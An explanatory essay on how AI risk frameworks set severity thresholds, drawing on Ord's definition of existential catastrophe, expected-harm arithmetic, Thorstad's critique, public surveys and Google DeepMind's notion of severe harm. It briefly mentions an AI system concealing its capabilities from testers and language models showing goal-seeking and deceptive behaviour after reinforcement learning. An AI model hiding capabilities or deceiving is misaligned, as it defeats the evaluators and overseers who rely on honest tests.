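# Existential risk as a benchmark for severe harm in AI risk frameworks

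## Severity, likelihood and thresholds: the basic terms

An AI risk framework is a set of rules or definitions that identifies which harms from artificial intelligence are bad enough to call for special precautions before anyone is harmed. Companies, legislators and researchers have all written such frameworks. Some authors put existential risk at the top of their scale. The philosopher Toby Ord ties existential risk to the destruction of humanity's longterm potential in *The Precipice* (2020). Defining the worst case this way doesn't determine how far below it the special precautions should begin, and the published answers differ by a factor of millions.

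Older industries mostly learned safety from accidents, which engineers studied and regulators used to change the rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, doubt that this will be enough for AI, because some harms could be global or irreversible, capabilities may improve before safeguards exist, a system might conceal its capabilities from testers, and competition pushes companies to move quickly. Irreversibility matters most here. Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. The argument is weaker for smaller harms, since a country that loses a thousand people to an attack can still investigate and change its laws. Precautions also cost money and delay useful products, so nobody can take the strictest ones against every harm.

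### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

Severity is the amount of damage an event does if it happens, in deaths, injuries, money or some other unit. Likelihood is the probability that it happens within a stated period. Risk combines the two. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined it as a set of triplets, each consisting of something that could happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Long lists of triplets are awkward to compare, so analysts often reduce them to one figure, the expected harm. They multiply the severity *s* of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and add up the results:

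Expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

Suppose one kind of accident kills one person and happens 100 times a year, while another kills a million people and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given year. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year from the first kind and 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 deaths a year from the second. But someone who recorded these accidents for a century would have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the second kind, and would then conclude from the statistics that only the first kind mattered.

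Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, counted the deaths that people deliberately inflicted on one another between about 1820 and 1950, from single murders to world wars. Brian Hayes reviews the figures in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002). The two world wars killed some 36 million people, about 60 percent of the total, so a count made in 1913 would have missed most of the deaths. Murders and other quarrels with one to three victims killed 9.7 million. Everything in between, hundreds of wars and thousands of smaller fights, made up less than a quarter of the total.

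Expected harm is a crude measure. A certain loss of 1,000 lives every year and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing a million have the same expected harm, but regulators treat them differently. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and found that many regulators set one limit for the death of an individual and a separate one for events that kill groups.

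Errors in the probabilities are a bigger problem. If the true chance of the million-death accident is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, its expected harm drops from 1,000 deaths a year to 10, and the common accident then has the higher expected harm. Errors of that size are quite possible for AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some of the gravest risks, such as losing control of AI systems, have no relevant historical record, and that a single numerical score can make an uncertain estimate look precise.

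For deliberate misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific calculation. It multiplies the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of each success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. The result is the harm that AI adds. In an invented example, people attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year without AI, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million. If an AI system raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 percent, the total is $60 million, of which AI accounts for $40 million. The success rate is often a product too, because an attacker must get through several stages in a row. If there are four stages and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 50 to 70 percent, the overall success rate nearly quadruples,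 from about 6 percent to 24 percent.

### What a frontier safety framework does

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting the most serious risks of its most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such rules, including thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company had dealt with them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

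The core of most frameworks is a set of if-then rules. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities during training and before release. If the results reach a threshold fixed in advance, the developer must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) more closely, restrict what users can do with the model, or stop. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine contain thresholds for abilities, nine give conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. In the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, thresholds mark the point where a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards, so crossing one need not mean that disaster is close. A developer that decides to go ahead may then defend its decision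 with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### From a harm threshold to a capability threshold

A harm threshold is an amount of damage, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training towards a biological weapon. Testers can check for that ability before release, when the harm has not yet happened. The harm threshold matters earlier, when a company decides which abilities to test for. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a capability threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. That definition is incomplete until someone specifies how much harm counts as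 severe.

Koessler and colleagues describe how to get from the damage to the ability. A biological example with invented numbers shows the steps.

1. The company picks a harm threshold: an attack that kills 1,000 people.
2. It decides how much likelihood it will accept, say a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that such an attack succeeds. Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a limit that joins a severity to a likelihood in this way.
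3. Analysts build a risk model, a map of the routes from intention to harm. They estimate that 100 people in the world have both the wish and the basic training to attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1-in-10-million chance of success in a given year without AI. Together that makes 1 in 100,000.
4. The total can therefore rise tenfold before it reaches the limit. The capability threshold goes at the level of help that would make each of the 100 people ten times likelier to succeed.
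5. Evaluators design tests for that level of help. If a model reaches it, the company must add safeguards that bring the chance back down, or hold the model back.

If the harm threshold were lowered from 1,000 deaths to 10, cruder attacks, which more people could carry out, would count as severe, and a weaker model would be enough to use up the margin. The number of deaths chosen as the threshold therefore affects which models face the strict rules.

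Few companies have worked through these steps in public. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks against practice in other high-risk industries, every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

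Part of the explanation is that the numbers are poor. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive industry-wide numerical thresholds. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure. For cyberattacks, they produced one but had to rely on their own judgment for many of the inputs. Even the damage cybercrime already does is uncertain. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

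Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, since tests of ability are much more reliable than estimates of risk. That seems sensible, but a test of a model does not measure how many people want to misuse it or how well hospitals and network operators would cope. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate once their link to a concrete harm is lost. This is a good reason to write down the harm threshold even where nobody can calculate much from it, because outsiders can then at least see what the capability threshold is meant to prevent.

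### A scale from one death to everyone

Richardson wanted to put murders and world wars on one graph, so he borrowed an idea from astronomy and gave each conflict a magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. Each step up the scale means ten times as many deaths. The same scale works for harm thresholds. Its top corresponds to the death of everyone alive, 8.2 billion people according to the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026).

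| Deaths | Magnitude | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A single murder |
| 50 | 1.7 | Close to the line in two US state laws, which also count serious injuries |
| 1,000 | 3 | The biological example above |
| 1 million | 6 | Seven wars on Richardson's list, among them the American Civil War, are of about this size |
| 820 million | 8.9 | A tenth of humanity |
| 8.2 billion | 9.9 | Everyone |

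The range of severity spans almost ten powers of ten, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 90,000 deaths. Researchers and legislators use "catastrophic" for widely separated parts of this range. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, while California and New York apply it to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, a threshold about seven powers of ten lower.

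Richardson also used logarithms because historians seldom know a war's death toll exactly but can usually place it within half a step on the scale. An estimate of 50 deaths with that margin covers everything from about 16 to about 160. Forecasts of what an AI system might do are unlikely to be more precise than estimates of deaths in past wars. When deciding in advance which models need safeguards, it therefore hardly matters whether a harm threshold is 50 deaths or 100, but it matters a good deal whether it is 50 or 5,000.

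Every framework with a harm threshold has to put it somewhere on this scale. If the threshold were at magnitude 0, each fatal self-driving car crash would trigger rules meant for engineered pandemics. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and a safety team that had to treat all of them as potential disasters would have little time left for the real ones. If the threshold were at magnitude 6, an attack that killed 100,000 people would not trigger the strictest rules. These problems explain the interest in an intermediate threshold, which lies between everyday harm and existential catastrophe.

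Setting a risk threshold takes judgment as well as arithmetic, because it depends on what people will give up for safety and how cautious they want to be when the estimates are bad. Companies now make that choice implicitly each time they release a model, but Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the better claim to make it. A framework can also have more than one threshold. Many industries use an upper limit that no operator may exceed and a lower one above which operators must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

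Death counts become a poor guide to severity near the top of the scale. A disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity and one that killed everyone would both have a magnitude of 9.91, to two decimal places, although the first would leave 82 million people who might rebuild. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could close off humanity's future with comparatively few deaths, and would then have a far lower magnitude.

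## Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe

Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe by what humanity could still become after a disaster, which avoids the limits of death counts. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes the book's definitions of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

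Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes three forms of existential catastrophe, classified by the permanent outcome for humanity. Extinction leaves a world without humans. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive, but civilization never returns. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization continues, "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord does not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment, and he includes the potential of our descendants in humanity's potential, whatever species they belong to. The gradual replacement of *Homo sapiens* by flourishing successors would therefore not be an existential catastrophe.

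### Disasters that people recover from

Under this definition, a disaster can kill most people alive without being an existential catastrophe. If a pandemic killed five billion people and the survivors took 400 years to rebuild their cities, science and population, it would be by far the worst event in history, but it would not have destroyed humanity's longterm potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed very few people.

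Ord applies the test strictly. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he puts the death toll of Covid at more than 25 million and says it was not an existential risk. He also explains that he rated nuclear war no higher in *The Precipice* because scientists knew of no way an all-out war with the arsenals of the time could cause human extinction, and he had found no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilization. A nuclear exchange that killed hundreds of millions of people would therefore probably not meet his definition.

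Ord deliberately left vague how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his explanation that the loss may be nearly complete, leaving some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery, so long as "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A permanent loss of half that potential would seem not to qualify. The vagueness matters to anyone who uses the definition as a fixed point. Google DeepMind, for example, uses it for the upper end of its idea of severe harm, so that upper end is also a little vague.

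The word "potential" is also ambiguous. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to judge a catastrophe by its outcome or by the prospects at the time, and whether to measure those prospects by lost potential or by lost expected value. Suppose a collapse leaves the survivors a 1-in-10 chance of rebuilding. If potential means the best future still within reach, they have lost none of it, since a full recovery remains possible, but they have lost 90 percent of the expected value. If they then rebuild, no existential catastrophe took place when judged by the outcome. Ord's allowance for a remote chance of recovery puts him closer to the expected-value reading, which is more useful for safety rules because a developer has to decide before anyone knows the outcome.

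### Bostrom's grid and Parfit's three outcomes

The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential risks* (2002), he sorted risks on a grid by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). He named probability as a third dimension but left it off the grid. An endurable harm is one that its victims can recover from or learn to cope with. A terminal harm kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects.

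| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | One person's death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

In 2013 Bostrom enlarged the grid so that scope ran from one person to all future generations, and severity from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. He classed existential risks as crushing harms that affect all future generations. His definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Researchers still use this definition. For example, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a journal review, gives the same wording. Ord's version is shorter and drops the reference to desirable development, but it covers mostly the same outcomes.

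Both grids clearly separate the worst category of risk but distinguish poorly among the rest. The 2002 version would class a war that killed half of humanity as global and endurable if humanity later recovered, which puts it in the same cell as the thinning of the ozone layer. Bostrom wanted to explain what was special about one category, so he did not need to rank the others.

The reason for treating that category as special goes back to Derek Parfit, who asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference was between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors could rebuild, and civilization is only a few thousand years old on a planet that may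 stay habitable for another billion years.

A rough calculation shows what his view depends on. Let *F* be the number of people who would live in future if there were no war, and *P* the chance that the survivors of the 99 percent war rebuild and go on to have that same future. Assume also, as many philosophers would not, that a future life that never happens counts as much as a death today. With 8.2 billion people alive, the step from peace to the 99 percent war costs about 8.12 billion deaths plus (1 − *P*) × *F* future lives. The step from there to extinction costs 82 million deaths plus *P* × *F* future lives. Extinction is the bigger step if

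(2*P* − 1) × *F* > 8.04 billion

If the chance of rebuilding is 90 percent, the future has to contain only about 10 billion lives for the inequality to hold, roughly the number of births in the next 77 years at today's rate. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a million times more. But if the chance of rebuilding is below one half, the inequality fails however large the future would have been, because the 99 percent war would already have destroyed most of it in expectation. Parfit's jump at the top of the scale therefore requires both a large future and survivors who are more likely than not to rebuild.

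### Lesser harms as existential risk factors

Taken alone, the definition gives lesser harms no weight at all. Ord adds them back through what he calls existential risk factors. A risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. He took the idea from public health, where smoking and unsafe water each contribute to many diseases. To measure a factor, he compares the total risk as things stand with the total risk if the factor were at the lowest level anyone could achieve:

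Contribution of a factor = Pr(catastrophe as things stand) − Pr(catastrophe with the factor at its minimum)

Ord's main example is a war between great powers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a war has a 20 percent chance of happening this century, and that existential risk is 25 percent if it happens and 15 percent if it doesn't. The total risk is then 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 15 = 17 percent. Ruling out the war would lower it to 15 percent, so the prospect of war contributes two percentage points. Ord's own guess is close to this. He thinks about a tenth of the century's existential risk, or more than one and a half percentage points, would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. By his figures, great-power war contributes more than climate change, which he puts at a tenth of a point, even though the war itself would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

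The same method could in principle give a weight to any harm on the scale. For example, if an attack killed 1,000 people and the resulting panic and reprisals raised the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000, the indirect effect among people now alive would be 8.2 billion × 0.00001 = 82,000 expected deaths, 82 times as many as the attack itself caused. But nobody can estimate a change of 1 in 100,000 in the probability of an event that has never happened. An analyst who guessed 1 in 10 million would get an indirect effect smaller than the attack itself, and no evidence would show which guess was better.

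Ord's discussion of Covid shows that it can be hard to tell whether a disaster raised or lowered existential risk. The pandemic exposed weak institutions, and political polarization soon replaced the early unity. It also served as a warning and showed that scientists could have several vaccines ready within a year, when the expert consensus had been that it would take at least two. Governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. A framework that graded harms only by their effect on existential risk might have to give a weight near zero to Covid, which killed 25 million people and was one of the worst disasters in living memory. Risk factors are a good reason to care about some harms more than their death tolls alone would justify, but they cannot replace a harm threshold.

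### The estimates and their revisions

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
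| All natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including some smaller entries | 1 in 6 |

Ord attributes more than half of the total risk to AI, and a thousand times as much to AI as to all natural causes combined. The natural figure has the best support, since our species has lasted some 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if nature often wiped out species like ours. There is no such record for AI. Ord asked readers not to treat any of the numbers as completely objective. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his statement that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude", but raises the concern that readers will anchor on them anyway. Ord thought each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range for AI of about 1 in 30 to 1 in 3. The estimates also account for the efforts he expects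 people to make against the risks, and he would have given higher ones for a world that carried on as usual.

Other people's estimates often concern different events. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50 percent chance of collapse by 2100, but a collapse need not be permanent. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median estimate was 6 percent for this century. Ord's 1 in 6 covers permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so it should be higher than an extinction estimate from someone who otherwise agreed with him. None of these numbers measures how likely an AI-assisted attack is to kill a thousand people, the sort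 of harm most safety rules focus on.

Ord returned to the subject in *The Precipice Revisited*. He repeated the estimates for climate, nuclear war, pandemics and AI but gave no new ones, on the ground that the originals were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had moved that far. He did say which way they had moved:

- Climate risk was down. Emissions were on a much lower path than the worst scenarios had assumed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and much of the existential risk had come from the chance that the climate was more sensitive than that.
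- Nuclear risk was up, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States due to expire in 2026 and a donor that had supplied about 45 percent of the field's funding gone.
- Pandemic risk had changed in both directions. Vaccines had become faster to develop, and better air filtration looked promising, but language models might help more people to make dangerous pathogens.
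- AI risk was mixed as well. Competition between the largest technology companies had made it worse, while governments had begun to take it seriously.

Ord says such an estimate can change because the risk itself changes or because we learn more about it. Lower emissions made the world safer, while the better estimate of climate sensitivity only showed that the danger had been smaller all along. Much the same distinction applies to a developer's tests. A model doing badly at a dangerous task is evidence that a risk is smaller than feared, whereas adding a safeguard reduces the risk.

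Ord's view of AI in 2024 rested partly on the shift from game-playing agents, which developers trained to win against an opponent, to language models, which were not inherently agents and had learned a great deal about human values from text. The scenario he had focused on in the book no longer applied directly. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Ord, covers how reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for those earlier agents, has since produced goal-seeking and even deceptive behavior in language models. This considerably weakens one of his reasons for lowering his assessment of the risk from AI.

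### The dispute over "potential"

To say that humanity has lost its potential, someone has to decide which futures are worth having. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) regard the study of global catastrophes as vital but argue that existing approaches to existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. The problems they list include the variety of human values, imprecise definitions and the danger of exceptional measures that people may take in the name of preventing catastrophe.

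In *Democratising Risk*, the later version of the work, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the definition more bluntly. They describe a dominant "techno-utopian approach" that defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value instead of by human extinction. They trace it to three commitments: utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing; transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond human biological limits; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They argue that most people do not hold these values, so it is odd and undemocratic for a field concerned with humanity as a whole to build them into its central term. They add that the approach suits the interests of elites who are helping to create the risks.

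The objection is strongest for catastrophes in which nobody dies. In his 2013 account, Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. An example would be ten billion people living contentedly on Earth for the next million years, with today's medicine and no interest in settling space. A transhumanist could see that as the loss of nearly everything that mattered, but many other people would call it a triumph and might reasonably object if a company or a government took drastic steps to avoid it.

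Ord has a partial answer. He doesn't say what the best future would contain, and his case for preventing catastrophe draws on several moral traditions. Extinction would kill everyone alive, betray the work of past generations and cut off future ones. Someone who doesn't care about settling the galaxy can still accept that killing everyone alive would be a catastrophe. Applying the definition to extinction therefore requires very little agreement about values, and roughly the same is true of a dystopia in which nearly everyone suffers. Agreement ends somewhere between those cases and one in which humanity lives contentedly for a million years but falls short of its potential. A framework that takes its upper limit from Ord would be easier to defend if it explicitly named extinction, permanent collapse and permanent tyranny instead of relying on the term "potential".

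### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the arithmetic rather than the values. Ord and Bostrom hold that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable because the future could be so large, and that the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Thorstad argues that these two beliefs are in tension.

He starts from a simple model that Ord himself had set out. Each century of human life is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, after which there is no more value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

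*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With Ord's *r* = 1/6, the future is worth *v* × (5/6)/(1/6) = 5*v*. Removing this century's risk completely, while leaving later centuries unchanged, makes humanity certain to survive the first century. Every term in the series therefore loses one factor of (1 − *r*), and the sum becomes *v*/*r* = 6*v*. The gain is *v*, the value of one century, and it is the same at any level of risk. If *r* were 1 in 1,000, removing this century's risk would raise the future's value from 999*v* to 1,000*v*.

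The gain is small because the people who survive this century face the same risk in each later century. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth a century of human life, which is still a great deal, but most projects reduce the risk only slightly. Cutting it by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

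He then tries assumptions more favourable to Ord. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth 10*v* and the hundredth 100*v*, removing this century's risk of 1/6 gains 6*v*. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 66*v*. Halving the risk in every century forever, which is far more than any known project could achieve, would raise the value of the future from 5*v* to 11*v*. These gains are substantial but far smaller than the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's estimate.

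Ord avoids this result by denying that the risk stays at 1 in 6. He thinks humanity is passing through a dangerous period that began with the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and will last a few centuries at most. The next stage is what he calls existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low. In *The Precipice Revisited* he describes the work as putting out the current fires and then building the norms, treaties and institutions that stop new ones from getting out of control. Thorstad agrees that this would change the result if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. With a risk of 1 in 6 per century during the dangerous period and 1 in 1,000 afterwards, his formula gives the following gain from removing this century's risk.

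| Length of the dangerous period | Gain |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 139*v* |
| 10 centuries | 33*v* |
| 20 centuries | 6*v* |
| 50 centuries | 1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first faces this risk for a weekend and will have a long life if they survive, so anybody in that position would spend heavily to get through it. The second faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

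The disagreement therefore depends on whether lasting safety is likely to arrive soon. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and acquire civilizational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad doubts that this would be enough. Unity, for instance, would lead governments to consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so considering everyone would raise the stakes for their governments at most twentyfold, far less than the argument needs. He is more impressed by an economic model from Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. His main doubt is that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the largest risks on Ord's list come from new technology, and safety technology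 can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Thorstad does not examine whether advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, because he considers that question too large for his paper.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the gain from removing this century's risk stays small only if it is nearly certain that the risk will never fall close to zero. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to a future in which the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 1 in 10,000 per century. In that future, removing this century's risk is worth about 1,389*v*. Averaged with a 99 percent chance that the risk never falls, the gain is still about 15*v*, and a lower risk in the safe period would raise it. The reply seems right on this point, since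 few people could justify being 99.9 percent sure that humanity will never become safe. But the value then depends heavily on small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate, which is a weak basis for calling it astronomical.

The objection matters less for a severity scale, because Thorstad disputes the value of reducing the risk, and extinction remains the worst outcome in his model. Parfit's comparison can be repeated with the pessimistic future of five centuries, which would contain about 65 billion lives at today's birth rate. If the survivors of a war that kills 99 percent of people have a 90 percent chance of rebuilding, going from peace to that war loses about 15 billion lives, and going from that war to extinction loses about 59 billion more, roughly four times as many. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives and the same chance of rebuilding, the second loss would be nine times the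 first.

### Whether the public sees a jump

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert and colleagues tested this. They asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 and 100 percent dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

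Each participant saw one of five versions. The basic version gave only the three outcomes. In another, the victims were zebras, and in a third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth added a reminder that humanity could recover and have a long future unless it went extinct. The last described that future as a utopia without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even if 80 percent of people died. Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran the basic and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

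| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of those with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

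Without prompting, about one in five members of the public agreed with Parfit. The others did care about extinction, but they didn't think it much worse than a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. In a separate American sample of 183 people, 78 percent called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. The share who agreed with Parfit rose when the victims were zebras and rose further with the reminder, so Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

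That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Half of the British participants who had just read about the long term still thought the first 80 percent of deaths made the bigger difference, and so did about 60 percent of the Americans. A clear majority gave the other answer only when the researchers stipulated a wonderful future and a guaranteed recovery, two of the points that Parfit's critics dispute. The researchers also didn't say in the basic version whether the survivors would recover, so someone who assumed they wouldn't could reasonably have given the majority answer to that version, as the calculation with *P* below one half shows. Still, the definition at the top of several AI risk scales comes from a community whose unprompted view of extinction most people don't share.

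Newer surveys by Coleman and colleagues asked how much priority preventing extinction should get. About two-thirds of Americans and 70 percent of Chinese respondents said that extinction within a century would be bad. When asked only about extinction, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven everyday issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and thought it would have to be 30 percent to deserve first place. In China the medians were 15 and 40 percent. The samples were small, between 143 and 251 people recruited online, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

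Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more vivid, and the median likelihood they then required for extinction to become the top priority was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other half. But when asked to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and matters such as healthcare and education, the two halves gave similar answers.

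## Google DeepMind: severe harm defined by its two ends

Google DeepMind builds its safety rules around the term "severe harm" but has never specified how much harm counts as severe. Its fullest explanation is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company published in April 2025. They write that an incident causes severe harm if it is "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They deliberately leave the exact threshold open and describe the two ends of a spectrum instead.

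At the lower end, Google DeepMind does not count any harm that happens regularly as severe. Its example is a self-driving car crash, since human-driven cars regularly have fatal crashes. At the upper end, it cites Ord and counts existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm. It says that whether anything in between is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and leaves that to society, which should judge by its own tolerance for risk and its own idea of harm.

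The undecided part is very large. It runs from a poisoned water supply that kills 100 people to a pandemic that kills billions.

### Harms that cannot wait for evidence

Shah and colleagues need the term "severe harm" because they recommend one method for severe harms and another for everything else. For most risks of a new technology, they favour "observe and mitigate". A developer releases the technology to more people in stages and looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults). It then adds safeguards against the harms that occur in practice. Acting earlier can backfire, because rules based on guesses may remove benefits without reducing harm. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

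The method fails when the first incident would already be intolerable. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out by calculation. Shah and colleagues want developers to take the same precautionary approach to severe harm from AI. They admit that this creates an "evidence dilemma", since safeguards designed before anyone has seen the harm are more likely to prove useless or counterproductive. As a compromise, they propose working now on dangers that could follow from foreseeable improvements in AI and putting off the more speculative ones. This relies on AI abilities growing without sudden large jumps, so that researchers get some warning.

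This purpose suggests a way to look for the boundary, although the paper does not pursue it. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected danger is real, *k* the number of incidents that would happen before the developer found and fixed the cause, *s* the damage from each incident, and *C* the cost of taking precautions in advance, including the benefits that people lose through delay. Waiting for evidence then costs *p* × *k* × *s* on average. If the precautions would work completely, they are the cheaper choice when

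*s* > *C* / (*p* × *k*)

If precautions cost $200 million, the danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and the developer would need two incidents to learn how to stop it, the boundary is $1 billion per incident. At a 1 percent chance, the boundary rises to $10 billion. The formula does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to fix the cause.

This calculation is crude, because it ignores how people value lives against money and nobody knows *p*. But it shows that the point at which waiting becomes unreasonable depends on the cost of the precautions and the quality of the evidence, so a figure that suits cyberattacks might not suit engineered pandemics. That is a good reason not to publish one number for all severe harm, but it doesn't justify publishing no numbers at all.

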